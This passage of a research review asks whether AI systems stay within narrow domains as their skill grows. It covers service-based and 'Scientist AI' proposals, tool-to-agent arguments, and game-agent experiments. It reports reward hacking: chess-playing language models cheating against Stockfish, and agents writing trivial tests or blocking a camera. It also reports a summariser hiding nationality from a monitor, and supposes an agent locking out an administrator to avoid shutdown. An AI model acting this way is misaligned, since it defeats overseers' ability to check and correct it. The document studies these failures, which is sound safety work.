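Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services. One service translates text, another designs engines, and another predicts whether people would approve of a plan. Some services develop new ones, so the collection as a whole can take on any task, though no single service needs a broad goal. Drexler relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. People usually cite the thesis to warn that a highly intelligent machine could have a terrible goal, but Drexler points out that such a machine could equally have a small goal that ends when its task is done.

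Restricting information helps keep Drexler's AI services bounded, because a system can't act on information it never receives in training or use. He concedes that a system can infer some of what it isn't told, but only within limits. For example, nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics without any knowledge of language.

Drexler also assumes that developers score a service partly on the computing time and memory it uses, so abilities it doesn't need count against it. He writes that well-optimized components will have no spare time for thinking about world domination. On this view, stronger optimization makes a system narrower, much as designing a car for racing leaves it unable to carry a busload of passengers. This goes further than the claim that skill leaves a system's domain unchanged.

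The argument from cost has weakened since Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. People now get translations from general language models that can also plan a trip and write software. Training one large model for a thousand jobs can be cheaper than training a thousand small ones, and one customer may pay for an ability that another has no use for. The comparison with race cars and buses depends on someone building a separate vehicle for each job.

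Drexler's argument does not require services to know little about the world. He argues that a translator may work better if it knows a lot about the world, and that it remains safe if its task is only to translate. In terms of the formal argument, M can be wide so long as A and U stay narrow. But then limiting information adds little safety, which depends instead on how developers define the task and what they let the system do.

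### A scientist that only answers questions

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) drops the limit on M and proposes a "Scientist AI" that would learn as much about the world as possible but have no goals in it. Its world model would propose cause-and-effect theories to explain the data. Its inference machine would take a question X and a possible answer Y and return the probability that Y is true given X. For example, X might describe a patient's symptoms, and Y might be "a bacterial infection caused the fever".

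The paper says that dangerous agency needs intelligence, the ability to act, and a preference for some outcomes over others. By its definition, a chess engine has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A Scientist AI would have no such preference, and its only action would be to report a probability.

Bengio and colleagues expect several design choices to keep the system's domain bounded. Training uses a fixed dataset and changes only the system's parameters, so nothing the system could do in the world would improve its training score. The system answers each query without memory of earlier ones. Each question should also have exactly one correct probability, leaving the system no freedom to choose an answer for its effects.

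Forecasts that influence events threaten the last of these. Suppose depositors trust the system's forecast of a run on their bank (own example). A forecast of 5% keeps them calm and makes the chance 5%, while a forecast of 90% sends them rushing to withdraw their money and makes the chance 90%. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy alone does not determine which one the system gives. The paper proposes asking instead how likely a run would be if nobody ever saw the forecast. That question has one answer, although the bank's managers may have wanted to know what would happen after publication.

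The remedy also has a technical weakness. A conditional probability is the probability that a claim and its condition are both true, divided by the probability of the condition. If the system's data rule out the imagined situation, this becomes zero divided by zero, and any answer fits the training objective. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a second copy of the system to judge whether releasing an answer would cause harm.

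They also claim that a Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power, because it would come closer to the one correct answer. A hidden agenda would make a theory longer, and the system assigns lower probability to longer theories. Ten extra bits of description divide a theory's initial probability by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Plotting would also use up computation that the system needs for accurate predictions. This last reason probably weakens as computing power grows, because each extra unit of computation then improves accuracy less, so wasting some of it reduces accuracy less.

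No one has built such a system at the scale of today's leading models. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried the necessary inference methods only on short theories in particular fields. Their proposal gives a reason to think a very knowledgeable system could stay bounded, but no one has demonstrated this yet.

### General language models start out broad

The most obvious objection to this argument is that developers no longer build their most capable systems for one domain. Carlini explains that a chess-playing model used to need a description of the board, the pieces and the aim of the game, followed by training against itself. In September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model that could play chess without either.

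A language model's actions (A) are strings of text, and its model of the world (M) includes whatever helped it predict its training text, including referees, computer files and the many ways people cheat at games. The formal argument is still valid for such a system, but it rules out much less, because A and M were already wide before anyone asked the system to play chess.

Morris (2025), in *Sore loser*, reports that some language models cheated when researchers set them to play chess against Stockfish. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, got help from Stockfish itself. A stronger version of a traditional engine would never do this, because asking another program for moves is not among its actions. The language models had both wider knowledge and a wider choice of actions than a traditional engine, so we can't tell from this result which mattered more.

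*Chess bots do not have goals* predicts that someone could train a language model to be very good at chess without giving it any desire to win. This is plausible if the training rewards only good legal moves, but much less plausible if it rewards winning and the model can edit the file that stores the position. Editing the file would then earn reward, so training would make it more likely. For a general model, then, the limit on its domain depends on what developers reward and which actions they allow, and a mistake in either can remove that limit.

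A broad model can still keep to a narrow task. Christiano replied to Soares that a model may work hard at whatever its prompt requests without being attached to any outcome. But this is a claim about how training shapes a model's behaviour, so it needs evidence from trained models, which the formal argument can't supply.

### An agent made from an adviser

Even if a component stays bounded, someone can build a broad agent around it. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes a proposal by GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky that advanced AI should work as a tool, like Google Maps. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would score highest, but the tool then explains the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky found this similarity reassuring because programmers can choose to build the tool. It also means they can turn the tool into an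 agent by changing one step.

Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could do this to a Scientist AI. The user writes a program that repeatedly asks what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and includes the new observations in the next question. Suppose the goal is to keep a website running (an example not taken from their paper). Every minute, the program lists 50 possible commands, asks how likely the site is to be up tomorrow after each one, and runs the command with the highest probability. Although the forecaster has no goal or memory, the whole arrangement repairs the site after many kinds of faults, so it is an optimizing system in Flint's sense. If one of the commands locks out an administrator who intends to shut the site down, an accurate forecaster will give that command a high probability, and the program will run it.

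Better forecasts make this arrangement better at overcoming obstacles, although the forecaster is as bounded as before. So whether skill produces a world-optimizer can depend on what one counts as part of the system. The formal argument also applies to the whole arrangement, but A is now the list of commands that the user wrote.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that the adviser may itself recommend the change from tool to agent. If someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan using any resources they control, the tool is one of those resources, and the best plan may well be to let it run things. The tool could recommend this simply by answering the question correctly, without wanting anything.

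Drexler accepts that people could combine services into a fully general agent, and that troublesome combinations might arise by accident. Bengio and colleagues would have another copy of the Scientist AI estimate the probability that a question or answer leads to harm, and block the question or answer if that probability exceeds a threshold. This check would stop the website program from locking out the administrator if the threshold were low enough and whoever wrote the program had included the check. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures are not enough and that laws and treaties will also be needed.

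### Why developers might remove the limits

Branwen argues that developers will want to remove them. His simplest argument uses the same reasoning as the case for lasting limits. If a larger set of actions A′ contains everything in A, then

best score available in A′ ≥ best score available in A

because a system with the larger set can always ignore the additional actions. An agent can do whatever a tool does and sometimes something better. Branwen notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

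It also assumes that a higher score is what people want. The language models that cheated against Stockfish had more actions available than a chess engine does, and some used them to win in ways that were useless to anyone interested in chess. When U measures the wrong thing, a larger set of actions includes more ways to score well while doing harm. That makes the inequality a weaker reason to widen A, though a developer who doesn't notice the problem will widen it anyway.

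Branwen's economic argument is that human review limits a system's speed. If a human reviewer accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, improving the software can at most double the system's speed. The table shows this for a decision on which the software and the reviewer each initially spend 30 seconds (own figures).

| Time the software takes | Total with a reviewer | Total without | Speed gained by removing the reviewer |
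|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 60 seconds | 30 seconds | 2 times |
| 3 seconds | 33 seconds | 3 seconds | 11 times |
| 0.3 seconds | 30.3 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 101 times |

Human review costs more as the software improves, though reviewers also catch expensive mistakes. Branwen mentions Knight Capital, the trading firm whose software malfunctioned in 2012 and lost a fortune before anyone could stop it. He takes this as a sign that profitable trading firms can't afford many humans in the process, but a firm could also conclude that it needs them. He grants that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the shift away from human review.

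His other argument is that systems that act will also become more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from. For example, a learner might need to find the point on a scale from 0 to 1 where the right answer changes from "no" to "yes". Locating it to within a thousandth takes roughly a thousand randomly chosen examples, but only ten if the learner picks each example to halve the remaining interval (this report's illustration of a result he cites). He also points to the Go program AlphaGo, which reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

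These examples support less than Branwen needs. Choosing which example to look at next and playing practice games are both actions, but neither affects anything outside the computer. Bengio and colleagues use AlphaGo for nearly the opposite purpose. Its practice games came from about a page of rules, so they reason that a system with a good model of the world could also generate its own training data without acting in the world. But Go's rules were known in advance, while learning the world's rules takes experiments, which Bengio and colleagues would have the Scientist AI suggest and humans carry out. That may be acceptable in laboratory work, but the humans would again slow the process down.

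### Whether a limit lasts and whether anyone keeps it

Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives reasons why people would replace a bounded system with a broader one. Those reasons would apply even if no bounded system ever outgrew its limits, so they don't refute the formal argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, claims both that companies are making AI systems more agentic because this makes business sense and users want it, and that systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. If only the business claim is true, developers could build a very skilled, bounded system if they wanted to, and regulators could require them to, but if the training claim is true, even developers who want such a system might fail to build one.

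Whether a design limit survives gains in skill and whether developers keep it are separate questions that need different evidence. Experiments that change only a system's skill can help answer the first. The answer is already fairly clear for traditional game engines but open for general models. It is also open for limits on how far ahead a system looks, since training for immediate reward may or may not produce a system that disregards the future. The second question depends on costs, customers and law, and answering it requires watching what developers do. Drexler expected competition to give people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. But his slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), call the services model "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and the prescriptive part works only if developers follow it.

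A system can become much more skilled while its domain stays the same, as happened in "advanced chess", in which humans and engines play as a team. Branwen recounts that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, the human partners were mainly picking among moves that engines suggested. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square. Now the humans mostly prepare openings. The engines' domain was the chessboard throughout, and people handed over the decisions because the engines had become better at making them.

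## Experiments on game-playing agents given more training, search or variety

Chess engines stay inside their game however strong they become. But programmers wrote much of their search by hand, so they provide little evidence about what training does to an agent that learns its own way of playing. Experiments on trained agents provide more. Researchers can add training, thinking time or new levels and see which failures go away. Many of these experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and used networks that are tiny beside today's language models. They are outdated as a guide to what AI can do, but they are still some of the cleanest evidence on which failures come from a lack of skill.

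### Learning to plan in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets inside a walled grid. It is a good test for short-sightedness because the player can't pull a box back, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network from rewards alone, with no built-in search procedure or model of the rules. The network has a memory and runs the same layers three times before each move, so it could in principle work out a solution in stages. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of ordinary test levels. When the researchers made the trained network wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level, with no new information, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. They took this as a sign of planning, since a planner should do better with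 more time to compute.

Complicated rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design. They trained probes, simple classifiers that make predictions from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever would. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, and their combined predictions usually traced connected paths from boxes to targets. The researchers could watch the network start on an appealing route, drop it when it proved blocked, and build a longer one. When they edited the activity to contain a different plan, the agent followed the new plan. During training, the plans emerged together with the ability to benefit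 from extra thinking time.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on harder levels. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Editing the plan changed the agent's action as intended in 49% of cases, and in 82.5% if the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted success in any of them. Editing matters because a network can contain information it doesn't use. A probe for the agent's own movements also made fairly good predictions, but editing the information it detected changed the agent's action in only 7% of cases.

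In these tests, six extra thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, with larger gains on levels that need longer solutions. The network solved some levels only with this extra time. Without it, the network pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early on those levels, so at least some of its short-sighted moves came from a lack of computation. Taufeeque and colleagues also report higher success rates with more training. The comparison network in the last column is larger but has no memory.

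| Training steps | Ordinary levels | Medium levels | Medium levels, network without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% | 18.6% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% | 39.7% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 70.4% | 50.0% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% | 59.4% |

Twenty times as much training cut the failure rate on medium levels from 52.1% to 23.4%. It also produced a habit that nobody had designed, in which the agent sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, even though every step carries a small penalty. Its plan improves faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere, and when the researchers gave it six free thinking steps, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. The agent had learned to circle to give itself more time to plan, which is direct evidence for the premise that training rewards the removal of a limitation, at least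 when one hasty move can forfeit the reward for finishing.

More thinking steps did not fix every failure. After the researchers replaced the network's final layers so that it could handle bigger boards, it solved some levels three to four times as large as those it was trained on. When they tested it on simple but long zig-zag corridors, it solved every one on boards up to 15 by 15 but failed on boards of 16 by 16 and larger, no matter how many thinking steps it had.

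It is less clear whether the network searches in the strict sense of comparing several candidate plans by a score. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for values attached to competing plans and didn't find them, though they had low confidence that none exist. A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explained part of the mechanism. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values travel back along it and erase its last few steps, which leaves room for another path. These negative values partly function as a score. If this counts as search, the Sokoban network was a weak searcher that became a stronger one, as the missing-skill premise predicts.

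### Agents that ran past the coin

More skill doesn't help in the same way when an agent has learned to head for the wrong thing. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and rewarded them only for reaching it. When the coin was then placed at random, the agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

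An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so a raw success rate can overstate how well it has learned to seek the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that a standard trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

The reward was correct throughout, but "go right" and "get the coin" earned identical rewards on every training level, so longer training on the same levels would have given the agent no reason to prefer the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random position in 2% of training levels, agents went for it far more often, and more randomization helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of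 the level could find coins anywhere in it.

A maze game in the study by Langosco and colleagues shows that two percent is not a general rule. The agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region. Agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, even though going there no longer always led to the reward.

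In another of their games, agents use keys to open chests and earn reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. This resembles a worry that training could lead more capable systems to pursue something for its own sake because it was useful as a means. But the keys were part of the game and had always been valuable during training, so the result doesn't suggest that an agent will start collecting resources that were never part of its training.

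*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a follow-up, explains why ordinary varied training can fail even when some levels separate the two goals. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one training level in 1,000 has its coin away from the end. An agent that always runs right collects 999 coins out of 1,000, so its average score is 99.9% of the best possible, and training that only approximately maximises the average could settle on it. The paper studies training that instead minimises the worst regret on any level, where regret is the gap between the best possible score and the agent's score. On the odd level the agent scores 0 where 1 was possible, so its worst regret is as large as it can be, and this training would reject it. The paper proves that minimising the worst regret rules out the failure in its formal setting, whereas approximately maximising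 the average does not. In small grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than random variation, though they didn't always find the policy that the theory describes.

CoinRun agents may not search at all. Langosco and colleagues say that an agent can learn the wrong goal without running any internal optimization, and they don't test for such optimization. When they made the wall at the end of the level passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Because the agent's actions didn't match these estimates, "its goal" is a summary of what it did on these levels, not something the researchers located inside it.

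### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a trained network with hand-written tree search and plays far better than any human. If being skilled in a domain made a program reliable in it, KataGo should be very hard to beat.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although they are poor Go players that lose to human amateurs. They lead KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group of the attacker's stones, then surround and capture the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. The attack also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

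One explanation, from a comment in the online discussion *Go has been un-solved*, is that KataGo's network had learned a simple local method for judging whether a group of stones is safe. Such a method could be right in more than 99.9% of positions, so training would rarely push the network towards a correct but more complicated method. The commenter attributed this partly to the type of network, which processes the board in small overlapping patches, and partly to how rarely rings appear in ordinary games. The earlier arithmetic on long tasks leads to the same expectation, since training removes failures only if they are common enough to reduce reward.

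Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Practice on the weakness.** KataGo's developers had begun to start a small share of its practice games from positions containing such rings. The share was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers trained an attacker, trained KataGo to beat it, trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo, and so on for nine rounds.
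- **A different network.** They built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a type of network that does not share the patch-by-patch design.

KataGo's practice made it immune to the original attacker, and the program that went through nine rounds usually beat all the attackers it had trained against. Freshly trained attackers won more often against the defended programs, and the table gives their win rates. "Visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move, and 64 are enough for the December 2023 version to play at a superhuman level. The figures come from Tseng and colleagues, except for the 27%, which comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by their institute, FAR.AI.

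| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, after practice | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, after more practice | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
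| The same | New "atari" attack | 512 | 81% |
| The same | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision-transformer program | New ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

More search helped against some attacks. Eight times as much search cut the win rate of the "atari" attack, a variant of the ring attack, from 81% to 4%. The "gift" attack, which tricks KataGo into giving away two stones, also became weaker as KataGo searched more. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* suggested that such attacks delay the damage until just beyond where the program looks ahead. If that is right, they work because the program searches too little. But other ring attacks still won about half their games against a program using a thousand times the search it needs to beat humans.

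The transformer result also undermines part of the explanation based on network type, because a quite different network had the same blind spot. Tseng and colleagues think the remaining possible cause is self-play, in which a program trains by playing copies of itself. A copy has the same blind spot, so it never exploits it.

Defending against a fixed attack took relatively little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. But a new attacker can be trained after the defence is fixed. The "atari" attacker needed less than 5% of the computing used to train the program it beat, and a variation that seems trivial to a human player could be a new problem for KataGo. Tseng and colleagues suggested that training against a varied population of opponents might work better.

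*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of that idea in a two-player fighting game. Almost all the agents trained in two-player games were harder to exploit than an agent trained alone, which suggests that methods using a population of opponents can help. But a newly trained attacker learned to beat every agent in more than half its games, and human players could beat them rather consistently with a defensive stance and well-timed low kicks. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes experiments in small card games and a few other environments, where an adversary removed some of an agent's legal actions at carefully chosen moments. In one family of poker games, well-chosen removals did 2.2 times as much damage as random ones when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531. Further training did not restore the agents' performance. These agents are much simpler than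 KataGo, but losing an action is more like the obstacles a world-optimizer would face than encountering a strange board position is.

These results count against the idea that great skill automatically makes an agent robust, but they don't show that a skilled agent is easy to stop. The attackers could query KataGo's network as often as they liked and train for months of computing time against a copy that never learned from its losses. Few obstacles in the world arise under those conditions. KataGo still beats nearly everyone who hasn't studied its weakness, and a more general system could do a lot of damage before anyone found its few exploitable blind spots.

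### Training on a very wide range of tasks

Sokoban and Go agents each learn a single game. DeepMind's XLand project tried to produce broader skill by generating tasks automatically. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes a simulated three-dimensional space in which software creates the landscapes and the multiplayer games that agents play in them. The software adjusts the mix of tasks according to the agents' performance. Agents are trained in generations, and each new generation first learns from the best agent of the previous one. The researchers tracked scores from the worst tasks to the best, because an average can hide total failure on some tasks.

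The resulting agents handled most of the held-out tasks without further training. They failed completely on only a small percentage, which the researchers say were also impossible for humans. With a short period of additional training, the agents could also learn complex tasks from outside the training distribution. XLand is therefore good evidence that skills from varied training transfer to unfamiliar tasks, within limits. The held-out games were new, but the same software generated them, with the same kinds of objects and controls.

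In experiments on the game Sokoban, greater network capacity and more varied training levels both helped agents to generalise instead of memorising. Guez and colleagues trained networks on 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 different levels. With 10,000 levels, their larger network did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on familiar ones, while a smaller network did 33.5 points worse. When the researchers tested the networks on levels with seven boxes instead of the four used in training, the larger one lost 3.5% of its performance and the smaller one 18.5%.

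But variety in training helps only with the features that vary. CoinRun's levels were also generated automatically, and their layouts differed enough to teach agents to get past unfamiliar obstacles. The coin's position did not vary, so when it was moved, the agents could still get through levels but did not reliably go to the coin. KataGo has a similar problem because it practised on an enormous number of positions, but very few with rings.

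Later methods try to choose the variation more carefully. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) discusses MAESTRO, which picks the level and the opponent together, because an opponent that is harmless in one setting may expose a weakness in another. The same work describes MADRID, which doesn't need to train an attacker to look for situations where a trained agent blunders. Such tools make it easier to discover which dimensions the training left out, but someone still has to define the space of levels they search.

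Training on more varied material doesn't guarantee longer-range planning either. Language models learn from far more varied material than any XLand agent, yet *SokoBench* (2026) found that reasoning models struggled with a simplified version of Sokoban once the solution took more than 25 to 30 moves, partly because they lost count of squares. Planning software helped only slightly. The specialised Sokoban network, with about 1.3 million parameters, holds plans roughly 50 steps long, though on different levels. *SokoBench* concludes that extra thinking time alone can't solve the problem, but that is a strong claim to base on models such as GPT-5-mini, a small model that others have since overtaken. The Sokoban network also gives reason for caution, because it became less short-sighted with training.

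### The fixed set of actions

In nearly all of these experiments, the actions available to the agents did not change. The Sokoban agent could move in four directions, and KataGo could make legal Go moves.

There were two small exceptions. The adversary in *When Actions Disappear* took actions away. And to check that the Sokoban agent's circles were deliberate, Taufeeque and colleagues trained new agents that could also stand still, at a lower penalty than walking. The lower the penalty for standing still, the more the agents stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total time they spent stalling stayed about the same. The agents took up a new action because it served a purpose they already had. If this happens more generally, giving a system more actions could change its behaviour a lot without changing its skill or aims. But all the actions these agents had, including standing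 still, affect only the game.

This makes it hard to learn anything from what the agents didn't do. KataGo has no move that would let it resist being switched off, so its record isn't evidence of whether similar training would lead a system with more options to resist. Each game also starts from scratch, and nothing a Sokoban agent does on one level can help it on the next, so its training never rewarded it for pursuing anything beyond the current puzzle. The experiments show skill and persistence carrying over from familiar levels to unfamiliar ones, but they could not have shown either carrying over from the game to the computer running it.

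## Experiments on training for short-term reward

The Sokoban agents learned to plan because the reward for finishing a level also credited the early moves that made it possible. Developers can withhold that credit and reward each action only for its immediate result. Greenblatt's hourly ratings would do something similar. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since tested a training method of this kind against ordinary reinforcement learning. In each comparison, both agents get the same feedback, but only the ordinary agent's early actions earn credit for later rewards. This is close to a direct test of the premise about reward.

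### Three objectives for one agent

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose, at every step, the action with the highest expected total of present and future rewards, where the discount factor γ sets the weight of later rewards, as in the power-seeking theorem. Myopic training sets γ to zero, so that only the immediate reward counts. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a third objective:

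reward now + an overseer's estimate of the action's future usefulness

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The overseer, which can be a person, a hand-written rule or another AI model, has to estimate an action's long-term value without seeing what the action led to. The agent can then learn actions whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer expects those benefits.

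Suppose an agent runs a shop for two days (my own example). On the first day it can sell everything on the shelves, restock them, or rewire the till to count each of the second day's sales twice. The table shows the rewards and the totals under each objective, with γ set to 1 for ordinary training.

| First-day action | Reward, day 1 | Reward, day 2 | Overseer's estimate | Ordinary total | Myopic total | MONA total |
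|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell everything | 5 | 1 | 1 | 6 | **5** | 6 |
| Restock | 2 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 2 | **8** |
| Open up the till | 1 | 10 | 0 | **11** | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary training favours opening the till, myopic training favours selling everything, and MONA favours restocking. MONA discourages the trick with the till even if the overseer never discovers it, as long as the overseer sees no reason why opening the till would help the shop.

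Adjusting the discount factor γ can't achieve the same result, because no value makes restocking the best choice. The agent sells everything when γ is below about 0.44 and rewires the till when it is above that.

### Which later events the agent has a reason to influence

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about this using diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Their proof relies on an earlier result that an agent has an incentive to control an event exactly when a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that event, to something included in its objective.

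Under ordinary training, the first day's action affects the state of the shop that day, and through it the second day's state and reward. The objective includes the second day's reward, so the agent has an incentive to control every state and reward along the way. Under MONA, rewiring the till still changes what happens on the second day, but the objective for the first day's action includes nothing that happens then. By the theorem, a MONA agent has an incentive to control the state its action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but no later state or reward.

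The proof does not depend on the agent's skill, so an extremely skilled MONA agent would have no more incentive than a clumsy one to prepare a trick for the second day. But the agent does have an incentive to control approval, and a more skilled agent may be better at winning it. If the agent convinced the overseer that opening the till was maintenance worth 8 points, the action would score 9 and beat restocking. The theorem also describes only what training rewards, and a trained network may pursue something else, as the agents that ran past the coin did.

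An agent trained on a short-sighted objective can still be capable. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA's best policy is also optimal if the overseer's estimates match what an optimal agent would go on to earn. If the estimates instead match what a human expert would go on to earn, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it can choose any action that improves on the expert's.

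### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

The experiments concern reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the designers did not want. MONA targets hacks that need several steps to work.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, solved programming problems in two steps. First, the model wrote ten tests for a problem, and a fixed copy of it rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. Then the model wrote a program and earned reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed. The researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it. They trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds.

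After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating heavily. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and submitted a program that returned the list unchanged. This earned slightly more reward than sorting because there was a small penalty for long programs. Later the agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on good tests that it had not written. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote better programs, so short-sighted training lost nothing the designers wanted in this experiment.

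In the second experiment, the same model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. In the invented data, the correct answer was always "accept" for Welsh applicants and "reject" for English ones. A sensible criterion, whether income exceeded expenses, gave the correct answer only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

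Over five seeds, the MONA agent scored about 0.4 and the ordinary agent scored more, although the monitor almost never objected to either. The ordinary agent was hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, although she earned barely more than she spent. When the researchers changed her nationality to English and nothing else, the summary stressed how little she had left. Swapping nationalities greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but didn't change the MONA agent's.

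In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still hid the information. This suggests that the monitor did not teach the agent to hide it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. The reward encouraged the agent to pass the information on, and its existing habits influenced how it did so.

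The third experiment used a 4×4 grid on which an agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The agent could get both boxes into the hole by first using one to block the camera's view. Each box in the hole added 1 point, each step subtracted 0.01, and a game lasted at most 50 steps. Two boxes therefore earned at least 1.5 points even in the slowest game, while one box always earned less than 1 (own calculation), so an agent that looked far enough ahead would always prefer to cheat.

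Here the researchers could set exactly how many steps ahead the agent optimised. When the overseer's estimates were accurate, an agent that optimised one step ahead pushed in a single box, and agents with longer horizons began to block the camera. When the estimates were less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though even with very noisy estimates, agents with some horizons performed well without cheating. In a version where blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons became safe. The safe horizon therefore depends on how many steps the cheat takes, which developers usually won't know.

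The researchers also trained neural networks on this task, averaging ten runs of each method. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from their released data:

| Training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA had worked only because it kept the agent from ever trying the cheat. They started MONA training from a network that always cheated. It gave up the cheat and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a network starting from scratch. All three runs gave similar results, which is good evidence that the objective itself works against cheating.

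An important weakness of these results is that the overseer's estimates in the grid experiment came from a policy that already solved the task as intended. Few overseers of advanced AI will know the solution in advance, so Heath tried replacing this ideal overseer with one that learned from examples. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were run with only one seed. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't show whether a learned overseer would stop a competent agent from cheating.

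Heath's replication is also partial. He re-ran the simplest version of the grid experiment, but the 91.5% and 0.0% figures come from the original researchers' files, and he did not repeat the programming or loan experiments.

Farquhar and colleagues also report a failed experiment, in which they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to take turns winning a series of auctions at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of signalling to each other, including hiding information in the size of their opening bids, but they never settled into cooperation and ended up bidding against each other, just as MONA agents did. A far-sighted objective gives agents a reason to plan ahead, but they don't always learn how to do so during training.

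### When approval depends on results

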